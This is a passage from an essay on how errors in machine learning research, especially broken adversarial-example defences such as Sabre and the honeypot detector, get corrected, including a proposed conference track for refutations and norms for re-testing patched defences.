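Blogs are faster and give the critic control over the text. Carlini announced the bug in Sabre's evaluation in his post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, dated 6 May 2024, the month of the conference. He updated his post about the InstaHide prize within two days, and a journal would have taken far longer to print a correction. But a blogger can change or delete a post without leaving a record, and no editor or independent expert has to check it before publication.

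Maini and Suri published their critique of EMNLP 2024's best paper in ICLR's blog track, a compromise between a personal blog and a research paper. ICLR's name makes the critique easier to find and trust, but readers of the original paper still have to look for it because it appeared at a different conference.

Unusually, the inventors of the defence in the InstaHide contest kept the record of successful attacks themselves. Anyone who looks up the contest finds both the attacks and the inventors' side of the argument, but only if the inventors keep the leaderboard complete and up to date.

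Informal records are easy to lose among other discussion. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, whose paper has almost 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on several websites until two researchers did so in a 2023 paper.

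Even a published critique may reach far fewer people than the original paper. In 2019 the online journal Distill published *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a response to a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the response has 2% as many citations as the original. Citation counts exaggerate the gap in readership, because people can read both papers and cite only the one whose method they use. But with a fiftyfold difference, many readers of the original probably never saw the response.

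### The channels compared

The table compares the main options. "Seen" refers to a reader who finds the original paper and doesn't search for criticism.

| Channel | Who can act | Authors must agree? | Seen by a reader of the original? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version on arXiv | The authors | Yes | Yes on arXiv's main page, if the authors name the error; perhaps not on copies | Yes |
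| Withdrawal on arXiv | The authors, or arXiv for a policy violation | Only if arXiv does not act itself | Yes on arXiv's pages, but not in an old PDF | Yes, and so do the earlier versions |
| Separate paper or comment on arXiv | Anyone whose text passes moderation | No | No, unless the authors link to it | Yes |
| Public comment on OpenReview | Anyone the conference allows, while comments are open | No | Yes on the paper's OpenReview page, but not in the PDF | As long as the site keeps it |
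| Retraction notice | The publisher | No | Yes on the publisher's page, but perhaps not on copies | Yes |
| Issue in a code repository | Usually anyone with an account | No | Only by those who check the repository | Until the owner deletes it |
| Conference poster | Anyone whose poster the conference accepts | No | No | If the conference publishes the text |
| Blog post | The blog's owner | No | No | As long as the owner keeps it online |

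No option in this table lets a critic acting alone record a correction that is both permanent and visible to every reader of the original. A separate arXiv paper is permanent but easy to miss. An OpenReview comment appears next to the paper, but the critic has to write it while comments are open, and readers of the arXiv or proceedings version won't see it. Authors can make a permanent, visible correction to their own paper by posting one replacement on arXiv with a notice on its first page.

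Authors and critics can partly make up for this by posting corrections in several places. A critic can post a paper on arXiv, open an issue that links to it, and ask the original authors to link to it in their next version. Authors who accept the criticism can put the same short notice in the arXiv paper, the code repository and their project page. These steps don't require a publisher, and they reach readers who would never search for a refutation.

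### How often authors correct or withdraw papers

Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers from all fields, with the reasons given for each withdrawal. These made up about 0.6% of the roughly 2.5 million papers on arXiv at the time. Rao and colleagues say there are few systematic studies of retractions in computer science.

This percentage is not an error rate for machine learning security, because it also covers other work and some withdrawals have nothing to do with mistakes. For example, when authors merge two short papers into a longer one, arXiv has them replace one and withdraw the other. The dataset also leaves out most of the events that matter here. The corrected attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere was posted as a replacement, so it would not count. A defence paper would not count either if someone else broke the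 defence and the paper was left unchanged.

A more useful study would start from papers with known errors. The ICLR 2018 study and the later one by Tramèr and colleagues together report twenty broken defences, and a researcher could check each defence's arXiv page, OpenReview page and proceedings entry for a mention of the break. The sample would be small and far from random, but the results would show how often a known break reaches readers of the original paper.

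Such a study would still underestimate how often authors accept criticism. Almost all the groups that Tramèr and colleagues contacted accepted the attacks on their defences, but readers would not know this unless the groups also changed their papers.

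## Whether conferences should publish refutations

A critic who can't persuade authors to correct a paper has no permanent way to put the error in front of that paper's readers. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to provide one. In their position paper, which NeurIPS published in 2025, they propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, a separate part of the conference for papers that challenge earlier work. They argue as follows:

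1. Conferences accept flawed papers and sometimes give them awards.
2. Conferences have no process for correcting those papers afterwards.
3. Changing peer review enough to keep flawed papers out is impractical.
4. Informal criticism gets no independent check, and few readers of the original paper see it.
5. Conferences should therefore review refutations as they review other papers, and link each accepted refutation to the paper it criticises.

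### Whether the premises hold

Schaeffer and colleagues describe five disputes over prominent work to show that flawed papers win acceptance and praise. One concerns *Privacy for Free*, the award-winning paper on dataset condensation. Another concerns a formula for how far a language model's output shifts when it writes several answers and keeps the best one. Researchers at OpenAI published the formula and presented it as exact, but later researchers showed that it gives only a loose upper bound. Several studies had already used it, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the correction changes those studies' results.

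In the other three disputes, some of the critics also wrote the position paper. They may well be right, but the list is not an independent sample. Broken defences are better evidence for the premise, because readers can check the breaks.

The large machine learning conferences do lack a correction process, though this is less clear for security conferences. The claim that review can't be reformed is easier to dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues point to reviewers' growing load and their lack of incentives and time, since they are unpaid and have only a few weeks. But the best reviewers get free registration, and NeurIPS can reject papers by authors who review badly, though such penalties are rare.

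Other researchers think better incentives or tools could help. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) also takes the view that polite requests to reviewers don't work, but proposes a credit system in which researchers earn points for reviewing and spend them at later conferences. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether language models can find passages that contain errors, so that reviewers can check them by hand. Some reviewers may already be using language models to write whole reviews. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), the company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

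There is a case for a track whoever is right about this, because some published results will need correcting however good review becomes. Even excellent reviewers can't reject a defence because of an attack that someone invents a year later. The track's reviewers would also be short of time, with only a few weeks, but their task should be easier because checking an error that a critic has already located takes less time than searching a whole paper for one.

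Informal criticism often stays where it first appeared. Keller Jordan found that a paper on Sophia, a method for training language models, had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. He said the research community wouldn't value a publication about this, and he never documented it outside Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers whose paper is flawed can point to its peer review, dismiss an unreviewed critic and wait until people lose interest.

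But a criticism can be vetted without peer review. Nobody had reviewed Fort's account of the bug in the attack on his defence, yet the researchers who wrote the attack could compare it with their own code, and they accepted it.

### What the track would accept

Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to judge a refutation by four criteria:

- **Rigour.** The critic gives strong evidence that reviewers can check for themselves.
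- **Substance.** The critique concerns a central claim, method or assumption. Reviewers should reject submissions that only complain about attribution or minor details.
- **Constructiveness.** The critique improves the scientific record and discusses the research, not the people who did it.
- **Significance.** The criticised work is influential, and the critique changes what the field believes.

A critique can accept a paper's measurements and dispute its assumptions. Several papers had reported that generative models degrade quickly when each one trains on the output of the one before. Critics accepted these results but objected that real developers would also keep the older human-made data. When the critics trained models on both kinds of data, they found little or no degradation. A track limited to failed reproductions might have rejected this critique, since the original results do reproduce.

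The significance criterion could discourage prompt corrections. A new paper has had little time to influence anyone, so a critic who finds a bug in its first month would have a weaker case than one who waits until a hundred papers have built on it. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues themselves complain that critics often respond too late. They cite a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning that re-examined more than 16 prominent papers, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the claimed improvements weren't real. Reviewers could avoid this problem by asking how important the original claim would be if it were true, instead of how many people have relied on it.

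The rule on attribution might also exclude one of the five disputes in the position paper. In that dispute, Francesco Orabona, one of the position paper's authors, objected that the core contribution of an award-winning ICML paper was already eight years old.

The proposal would give the criticised authors a special but vaguely defined role. Reviewers might check that the authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to respond. The authors could also reply during the review, and would probably take part "in a unique capacity", but Schaeffer and colleagues don't say whether the authors would have a vote. It would make sense to let them answer the critic and test the critic's code, because they know the work best, but not to let them decide the outcome, because they have the most to lose.

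### A sample refutation

Schaeffer and two of his co-authors wrote *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) to show what the track might publish. It criticises *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a paper on text generation rather than security.

A language model usually picks each new token at random from the more likely candidates. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p, a rule that discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the rule discards every token below 0.05. They reported that human judges consistently preferred min-p's output to that of top-p, a standard alternative. ICLR 2025 selected the paper for an oral presentation, and its review scores were the 18th highest at the conference.

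Nguyen and colleagues had posted the judges' raw scores online. The critics found that a third of the scores were for another standard method, basic sampling, which the paper never mentioned. They then compared min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three levels of randomness, for a total of 12 tests. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that min-p was significantly better in two of the 12 at a threshold of 0.01. Running more tests makes a false positive more likely, so a common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.0008, and none of the results met that threshold.

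Schaeffer says that Nguyen and colleagues pooled all their settings into a single test, including some where top-p had a badly chosen parameter. Weak statistical evidence undermines the claim that min-p is consistently better than the alternatives, though it doesn't show that min-p is no better than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their paper and ran a new human study. They also removed a claim that more than 54,000 code repositories used min-p, because they couldn't substantiate it. The critics had to rerun some of their work too. They had tested every model on maths problems with one prompt format, which they copied from a notebook supplied by Nguyen and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues told them that this format might not suit every model. With the standard format, the critics still found no consistent advantage for min-p, but it now scored higher on two models.

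Schaeffer objects that the authors changed their paper after the review ended, so no reviewer checked the new text. They acknowledged some of the changes in a public comment on OpenReview, but he calls that comment misleading and incomplete. A refutations track could have had independent reviewers examine both the criticism and the reply. It would probably also have improved the tone. Schaeffer's blog post accuses three of the ICLR reviewers of a lack of effort, and the constructiveness criterion would keep that accusation out of a submission.

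### Objections to the track

Few people seem to have responded to the proposal in print. NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* describes a panel at the 2025 conference that discussed it alongside two other position papers. In a paper that arXiv later withdrew, Li argued for a similar track in statistics journals. The best-developed objections are those that Schaeffer and colleagues raise to their own proposal.

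A sceptic could say that good refutations already get into the main tracks. ICML gave one of its two best paper awards in 2018 to the study in which Athalye and colleagues defeated most of the ICLR defences they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critical papers have a harder time in review, because reviewers often don't care about the criticised work or, less commonly, have ties to its authors. They cite Andreas Kirsch, a co-author of the min-p paper, who submitted a reproduction study to TMLR, a journal that invites such work, and still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. One case can't show that reviewers treat refutations worse than other papers. Showing that would require comparing acceptance rates, which is difficult because most rejected refutations are not public.

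A refutations track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues expect their criteria and the authors' right of reply to limit this. These measures should keep most bad critiques out of the programme, but reviewers would still have to read them, and the criticised authors would still have to answer them. The significance criterion also makes well-known papers the likely targets.

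The most serious objection is that refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the faulty attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and suggest strict standards, several rounds of discussion and a role for the original authors. Ordinary review might well have missed that bug, and a link from the defence's own page would then have made the wrong numbers seem more credible than they did in a preprint. For attacks on image classifiers, the track could require critics to submit their adversarial examples, so that reviewers could measure for themselves how much the images had been changed. The track would also need a way to correct its own papers.

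### What critics lack in security

Carlini writes that security researchers who think a colleague is wrong can simply break the defence, whereas in most fields critics can only complain and hope that people listen.

A break may still be hard to publish if the attack isn't new. The award-winning study by Athalye and colleagues introduced a new technique as well as its breaks, whereas Carlini called his one-line attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting". A conference that looks for new ideas has little reason to accept a paper about such an attack, even though a more elementary mistake is more embarrassing for the conference that missed it. The four proposed criteria don't require a new method, so the track would suit such corrections better than a main track does.

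A break doesn't always end the argument. When Carlini reported the bug, Sabre's authors said that the code they had released was incomplete. Their new version contained a component that their paper hadn't described. They said they had left it out because it wasn't fundamental to the method and space in a conference paper is limited. Carlini broke this version too, again by changing one line. The authors told him they had another fix, but he still didn't have it after six emails in six weeks and an appeal to the conference's programme chairs. He then published his post. The authors sent the code about three weeks later, and he broke it by disabling a single line. A track with a formal right of reply could set a deadline for the authors' response and establish which version of the defence is in dispute.

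Some wrong results can't be refuted with a working attack. If a membership inference attack has an inflated score, for example, a critic has to show that the benchmark is faulty, as Maini and Suri did for EMNLP's best paper. The case for a refutation track is stronger for such results, because a dispute about what a score measures needs expert judgement more than a working attack does.

Carlini ends his post with a standing offer to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a newly accepted defence and sends him the attack before he has posted his own on arXiv. The offer shows how little reward there is for this work. The defence has to come from one of four leading security conferences and mainly claim to protect against adversarial examples. He excludes machine learning conferences because they publish too many such papers. He believes that hundreds or even thousands of people could break these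 defences, and finds it strange that dozens aren't racing to do it.

The likely explanation is that publishing a break hurts its author more than it helps. Several people Carlini respects tried to talk him out of publishing the post, and he expected it to make him no friends. He had an established reputation, but a doctoral student may later need a job or a favourable review from the people she criticises.

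Schaeffer was reluctant even to thank his helpers by name, because he thinks people who question published work lose a lot and gain almost nothing personally. After he published an earlier refutation, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed to replicate the same work. If even a few of them had published, the others might not have wasted their time.

A paper at a major conference would help a young researcher's career more than a dinner would. But it wouldn't protect her from resentment, and the track might expose her to more. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that anonymous review may be unrealistic when the evidence includes public exchanges with the criticised authors, and those authors might take part in the review.

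### What conferences have done since

No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted the proposed track, but NeurIPS opened two narrower routes for critics in 2026.

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR 2018 to get researchers to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the challenge will be an official track of the December 2026 conference, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. The track depends on TMLR, which must accept a paper before a committee checks that it suits the track. Authors present their work at NeurIPS, but it is part of TMLR's proceedings, not the conference's.

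The organisers value careful failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations, and they also want studies that test a claim in new settings. But reproducibility has to be the central focus, so the track accepts only some critiques. An attack on a defence could qualify as a test of a specific published claim. Carlini's critique of DeepSec would fit less well, because one of the numbers he disputed was wrong even though it could be reproduced reliably.

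The track also covers only papers published since 2025 in top machine learning conferences and journals. Sabre would not qualify, because it is older and appeared at a security conference. The call does not give the criticised authors a formal role or provide for a link from their paper to the new one. The organisers set 7 October 2026 as the date for notifying authors of acceptance decisions.

The second route is the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, formerly called Datasets and Benchmarks. It now explicitly accepts critiques, audits and reproductions of earlier evaluations, and submissions don't have to beat existing results. A study showing that a membership inference benchmark separates texts by date would fit well. NeurIPS suggests the main track for theoretical negative results, such as counterexamples.

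Schaeffer and colleagues had cited this track, created in 2021, as a precedent for their own. NeurIPS set it up because researchers had too little incentive to publish datasets and benchmarks, and because the main track's reviewing criteria didn't always suit such work.

Some organisers have started to pay for checking. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to test that year's ICML papers claim by claim with coding agents, between 15 July and 2 August, and to publish what they found, including failures. The first 750 participants to join and apply could get $20 each in computing credit, and those with the best reproductions shared $4,000 more. An automated judge checked the published logs, and the organisers read them to confirm the winners. This funding reduces the cost of finding an error, but a participant who finds one still has to tell the paper's readers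 about it.

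## When a broken defence should be evaluated again

Authors often answer a break by changing the defence, or by objecting that the critic tested the wrong code. Somebody then has to test the new version so that readers know whether it works. This can take anywhere from an afternoon to several weeks, and the work is usually unpaid.

### Who owes the next test

When authors add a component to their defence after a critic breaks it, they are making a claim that nobody has tested, so they should test it. They know the component best, and they gain most if readers believe it works. If critics had to test it instead, authors could keep claiming that a defence works by changing a few lines each time it failed.

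Authors who say that they released the wrong code may well be right, since researchers often tidy their code before publishing it and can drop something by accident. They should then give readers the code that produced the published figures, along with evidence that it does produce them. Once a critic has that code, rerunning an existing attack usually takes little work, so it's fair to expect the critic to do it.

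If the attack was faulty, the critics should run the next test. The team that had attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere with oversized changes accepted this and published a corrected evaluation. Until critics do so, readers should ignore the break and go back to the evidence they had before it. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, that evidence was weak. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test with planted adversarial examples to the defence's original evaluation, the evaluation found only 60% of them, below the usual pass mark of 95%.

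Authors and critics may also disagree about which of these situations applies. In the dispute over Sabre, the authors said they were completing an unfinished code release, while Carlini said they were changing the defence.

### Sabre, one line at a time

The bug in Sabre's original evaluation was in its use of BPDA, which replaces a component's gradient with that of a smooth stand-in. Diallo and Patras had applied BPDA to the whole step that filters noise out of the image, but that step already had a usable gradient, so the stand-in gave the attack worse directions. Carlini removed the stand-in by changing one line of code, and the attack then reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

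Diallo and Patras replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and they published a new version. It included a step that the paper had not described, which rounds pixel values to a number of decimal places $d$ that depends on the perturbation bound:

$$d = \max\big(\min(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon) \rfloor - 1,\; 1),\; 0\big).$$

At a bound of 0.3, $1.25\,\varepsilon$ is 0.375. Its logarithm is about −0.43, which rounds down to −1, so $d = 0$ and the code rounds to whole numbers. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every pixel becomes either 0 or 1. At 8/255, the same calculation gives $d = 1$, so the code rounds to the nearest tenth.

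On MNIST, this kind of rounding gives real protection. An attacker with a bound of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3, but the rounding returns it to 0. The attacker can change the rounded value only of pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and most pixels are outside that range. A fair test of the second version would therefore compare it with an ordinary classifier that uses the same rounding, to see what the rest of Sabre adds.

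Rounding to tenths protects colour photographs much less. A change of 8/255, or about 0.031, can push a value across a rounding boundary if the value starts within that distance of one, which is true of about 63% of evenly spread values. Rounding then enlarges the attacker's change to a full tenth.

The code must also be given the attacker's bound in advance. This is legitimate because the threat model is public, but a plot of accuracy against the bound can then show differently configured defences at different points. With the bound set to 0, the code does no rounding, so clean accuracy measured at that setting would describe yet another configuration.

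In the second version, the attack lacked BPDA where it needed it, so it used the rounding function's own gradient, which was of little use. Carlini added BPDA, again by changing one line. According to the abstract of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, this reduced robust accuracy to "below baseline levels". The defence's authors could have caught both bugs by running the attack with and without a stand-in for each component and keeping the more successful result for each image.

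Diallo and Patras then said that the second version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. This is plausible, because rounding to tenths can do little for colour images. But after six weeks of emails and an appeal to the conference's programme chairs, Carlini still had no code, no description of the adjustment, and no pointer to it in the paper. The code that Diallo and Patras finally sent in late May 2024 changed about 300 lines, and the paper did not document these changes either.

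| Version of the code | What was new | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | – | Removed BPDA from the filtering step | 0% |
| Second version | Rounding of pixel values | Added BPDA to the rounding step | Below baseline levels |
| Late May 2024 | About 300 changed lines | Disabled one line | 0% |

Diallo and Patras said that they left the rounding out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the first release was incomplete without it. Carlini objected that if the defence needs the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the first break applies in full. The defence does seem to need the rounding. The first break reduced robust accuracy to 0% without it, so any robustness in the second version must have depended on it.

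Missing code could not explain the paper's figures, because the reported accuracy at a bound of 0.5 is above the grey-image limit, which applies whether or not a classifier rounds its inputs. The published evaluation therefore needed replacing even if code was missing, as claimed.

This account of the exchange comes mainly from Carlini, who was a party to it. He accepts that released code can have bugs, especially after someone has cleaned it up for publication. He complained that the authors kept adding parts that nobody could have built from the paper.

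### The honeypot defence

Carlini had a much better exchange in 2020 with the team behind the honeypot defence, which he broke in his recorded session. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) write in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* that he approached them after CCS had accepted their paper and offered to test the defence with stronger attacks. Their final version includes a section on his attacks, with his name in the heading.

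The team plants easy adversarial examples, called trapdoors, in the model. Images altered by an attack that finds a trapdoor produce similar internal features, and the detector rejects any image whose features are too close to this known pattern, called the trapdoor's signature. One of Carlini's attacks assumes that the attacker knows the signature and keeps the image's features away from it.

His other attack doesn't need this knowledge. The detector works because the trapdoors pull ordinary attacks towards the same features, so the attacker can make many ordinary adversarial examples and average their features to estimate the signature.

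Shan and colleagues tried two changes in response. They compared only a random 5% of the features each time, so that the attacker could not predict which, and they planted several trapdoors for each class. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature had succeeded almost 90% of the time against the basic defence. Choosing features at random reduced this to 40%, while extra trapdoors made little difference. Together, the two changes reduced the success rate to below 40% for an attacker who estimated the signature.

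A defence that fails 40% of the time is still weak. Shan and colleagues called their results preliminary and wrote that "much more work is needed" on both the defence and the attacks. They also concluded that defence papers should include more rigorous adaptive attacks.

Carlini (2020) limited his claim in the same way in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. He reported breaking the basic version of the defence, said he had not analysed the amended version, and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

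He helped to answer that question nine months later in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), which attacked four defences that use detectors, including this one. When an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, a step towards one goal often undoes progress on the other. The paper's attack removes the part of each step that would undo that progress. If the best step for fooling the classifier is 3 to the right and 4 up, and moving up makes the detector more likely to flag the input, the attacker moves only 3 to the right.

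Shan and colleagues had reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01 succeeded 2% of the time when the detector wrongly rejected 5% of clean images. The new attack succeeded every time at the same setting, and 93% of the time when the detector was strict enough to reject half of all clean images.

Bryniarski and colleagues mention the random choice of features as part of the defence, but report one set of results without saying how many features the detector sampled. They had converted the model from one software library to another, which could have accidentally weakened the defence, so they sent their adversarial examples to the original authors, who confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

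### What a break covers

These cases suggest one rule for later rounds: a break applies only to the version the critic tested. The 0% result for Sabre still holds for anyone who builds the defence from the paper, because the paper doesn't mention rounding. The rule also means that critics can't call a new version broken until they have tested it. Carlini followed it when he put "partial" in the title of his honeypot paper.

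A changed defence is a new claim. Bryniarski and colleagues seem to have treated the honeypot defence this way. They called all four of their targets "previously-unbroken", although Carlini, a co-author, had already broken the basic honeypot version. The description makes sense only if the amended version counts as a different defence.

Some repairs should not count as new claims. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze the running averages in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defence, they made the model behave as a reader would have expected. A workable test for a repair is whether a competent reader would have included it when building the defence from the paper. Sabre's rounding fails this test because nothing in the paper would have led a reader to add it.

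### Authors attack first

Authors who change a defence should attack the new version themselves before asking anyone else to. Running the critic's old adversarial images through it is only a transfer attack, and the images may fail merely because they were made for the earlier version. The authors have to rerun the attack with the new component included. For Sabre's second version, that would have meant trying the existing attack with BPDA on the rounding step.

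Researchers already routinely test the new defences they propose. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. More recently, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports results against strong attacks designed specifically for its defence. A patched defence has already failed once, so it would be odd to expect less testing of it than of a new one.

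Authors have little incentive to evaluate their own defences well. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, points out that someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely accept negative results. He doesn't think anyone plans a bad evaluation. But good evaluations take time, and authors with limited time will spend it on something else if nobody requires a good evaluation.

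Even a serious attempt to break a defence can fail for reasons nobody understands. Shan and colleagues had tried, without success, an adaptive attack that minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. Carlini used the same formula, and the detector's AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. He wrote that he could not explain why their attack had failed. The weight on the second loss may have mattered, since he found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked.

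Authors therefore need to run an adaptive attack on a new version before asking others to test it, but the failure of their own attack is weak evidence that the version works. They could strengthen this evidence by running the planted-example test on their attack, or by asking an outsider to test the defence before they announce the repair.

### Fixing the target

A critic can't test a defence that keeps changing, so the authors should freeze the code and trained weights before a new test. They should also provide the settings that reproduce their claimed accuracy. If they change anything after that, a new round begins and they must run another test of their own. Under this rule, Carlini would not have had to wait six weeks to learn what Sabre's authors wanted him to attack.

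The rule would also have helped in the dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where Fort objected that his critics had tested a weaker model than the one in his paper. Jie Zhang and colleagues explain that they used the official training code that was public because the larger models and the code for training them were not. Critics can only test models they have access to, so authors who want their strongest model tested have to release it.

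Critics should be equally precise about which version they attacked, and they should keep a copy, because a repository's owners can change the code later.

### Writing to the authors

When Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind the thirteen defences they had attacked, all but one acknowledged the attacks. That is a good result for a few emails. Writing to the teams also gave both sides the same facts before the paper came out, so no team had to learn from a preprint that its defence had failed.

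Sharing the altered images is particularly useful because it protects critics from their own mistakes, such as the oversized changes in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Converting the honeypot model could have caused a less obvious error, which the original authors were best placed to catch.

The original authors should not be able to delay publication by failing to reply or by promising another version. Sabre's authors had six weeks to share code that they said already prevented the attack, which was generous. A critic could avoid some of the ill feeling by setting a deadline in the first email and offering to publish any reply that arrives before it.

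Contact between a critic and a defence's authors also creates a conflict of interest when the critic later joins them or becomes the only person who checks their repairs. Carlini helped the honeypot team, but readers still needed a separate paper in which he stated what he had and had not tested.

### When critics may stop

If the same critic had to test every new version of a defence, a determined team could keep him busy indefinitely. Carlini compared Sabre to a hydra that grows a new component each time he breaks it. After the third break, he wrote that he was tired of the affair and that there was nothing new to learn from it. But he had promised an update, and he provided one. He posted three versions of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* between 6 May and 1 July 2024.

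A simple calculation shows why repeated failures justify stopping. Suppose a critic begins by thinking it equally likely that a team's versions hold up half the time and that they never do. After three failures, the probability that the team is of the better sort is

$$\frac{0.5^3}{0.5^3 + 1} \approx 11\%,$$

and the chance that a fourth version holds up is half of that, or about 6%. The starting assumptions are invented, and a team that has learned from its mistakes could do better than this. But the team can show that it has learned by publishing a strong attack of its own, and until it does, the critic has better uses for his time.

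Any fixed number of rounds is somewhat arbitrary. Two seems reasonable when both breaks used standard techniques that the authors had not tried. A critic might continue if they learn something new in each round about why the defence fails. The limit should apply only to the critic's obligations, and anyone else may keep testing.

A critic who stops testing new versions of a defence should describe the latest version as untested rather than broken. Its authors should not claim that it has survived just because nobody has attacked it. Readers can still treat the failures of earlier versions as a reason to doubt it.

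### Whether another look is worth it

The best argument for re-testing a broken defence is that some of its techniques may still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences but thought that some versions of the techniques in them might improve robustness. They added that anyone who claims such an improvement needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it. Jie Zhang and colleagues found that Ensemble Everything Everywhere did not provide high robustness, but said that its use of several resolutions could help people interpret models and generate images.

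Researchers have also given up on good ideas too early. Jie Zhang and colleagues give two examples, standard adversarial training and a faster form of it. Both came from revisiting ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. Adversarial training is now the main exception to the rule that defences without a mathematical guarantee end up broken.

Adversarial training returned because Mądry and colleagues came back to it with a stronger attack and invited others to break the result, not because critics kept re-testing each failed version. Mądry and colleagues had done the work that a new claim requires, which gave other researchers good reason to spend time on it.

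The case for re-testing is stronger when the attack was faulty. If nobody had rerun the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere within its bound, readers would still be relying on the faulty figures. A critic's mistake can end interest in a defence just as a real break can, and the researchers who proposed it can't easily restore that interest themselves, because readers will expect them to defend their own work.

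However, evaluating a defence again takes time. Carlini says that he and three colleagues spent two months on the thirteen defences in their 2020 study. If all four worked on nothing else, that is less than three weeks of one person's time per defence. Finding the attack was probably the smaller part. Carlini spent two and a half hours on the honeypot defence, which he describes as typical, and says that the attacks in the earlier study took about as long. Reading the papers, checking results, writing to authors and writing up the findings probably took much of the remaining time.

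A few people have done much of this work. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had spent nearly a quarter of his life breaking defences. When such a person evaluates the fourth version of one defence, they have less time for the dozens of other published defences that have never been tested. AI agents that write attacks could reduce the time this takes, but so far they have often failed on real research code for reasons unrelated to the defence.

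The record of patches is also discouraging. Carlini broke both revised versions of Sabre that he had received by the end of May 2024, and the honeypot defence failed again within a year of its repair. These are only two defences, and critics may be more likely to publish when a patch fails than when it holds. Tramèr and colleagues studied a larger group and found that many of the combinations they tested of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers claim that such combinations are stronger than either part. Adding a component can therefore weaken a model, and its designers may not notice if they test it with a weak attack.

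Critics with limited time should probably first re-evaluate defences whose only break came from a faulty attack, and those that kept substantial robustness under a sound attack. A patched defence can wait until its authors have described the change, fixed the code and shown that they tried hard to break the new version.

### A smaller claim instead of a patch

After a defence is broken, its authors can also claim less. Carlini says that defenders can choose a threat model, which is a normal part of security research, but not the attack. For example, a team might say that its defence protects only against attackers who can't see the model's parameters. It can't then exclude any attack that those attackers could use.

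The narrower claim needs its own test. Shan and colleagues had also claimed protection against an attacker who has the model but doesn't know the trapdoors' signature. Carlini broke the basic defence against that attacker too, by estimating the signature.

Conferences discourage authors from making the smaller claim. In Carlini's experience, reviewers reject good papers about restricted threat models and accept papers that promise high accuracy against every kind of attacker, though these are usually wrong. He would rather see authors do something modest well. If reviewers won't accept a modest version, a team whose main result has just been broken has little to gain from writing one, and will be tempted to look for a patch that restores the original accuracy.
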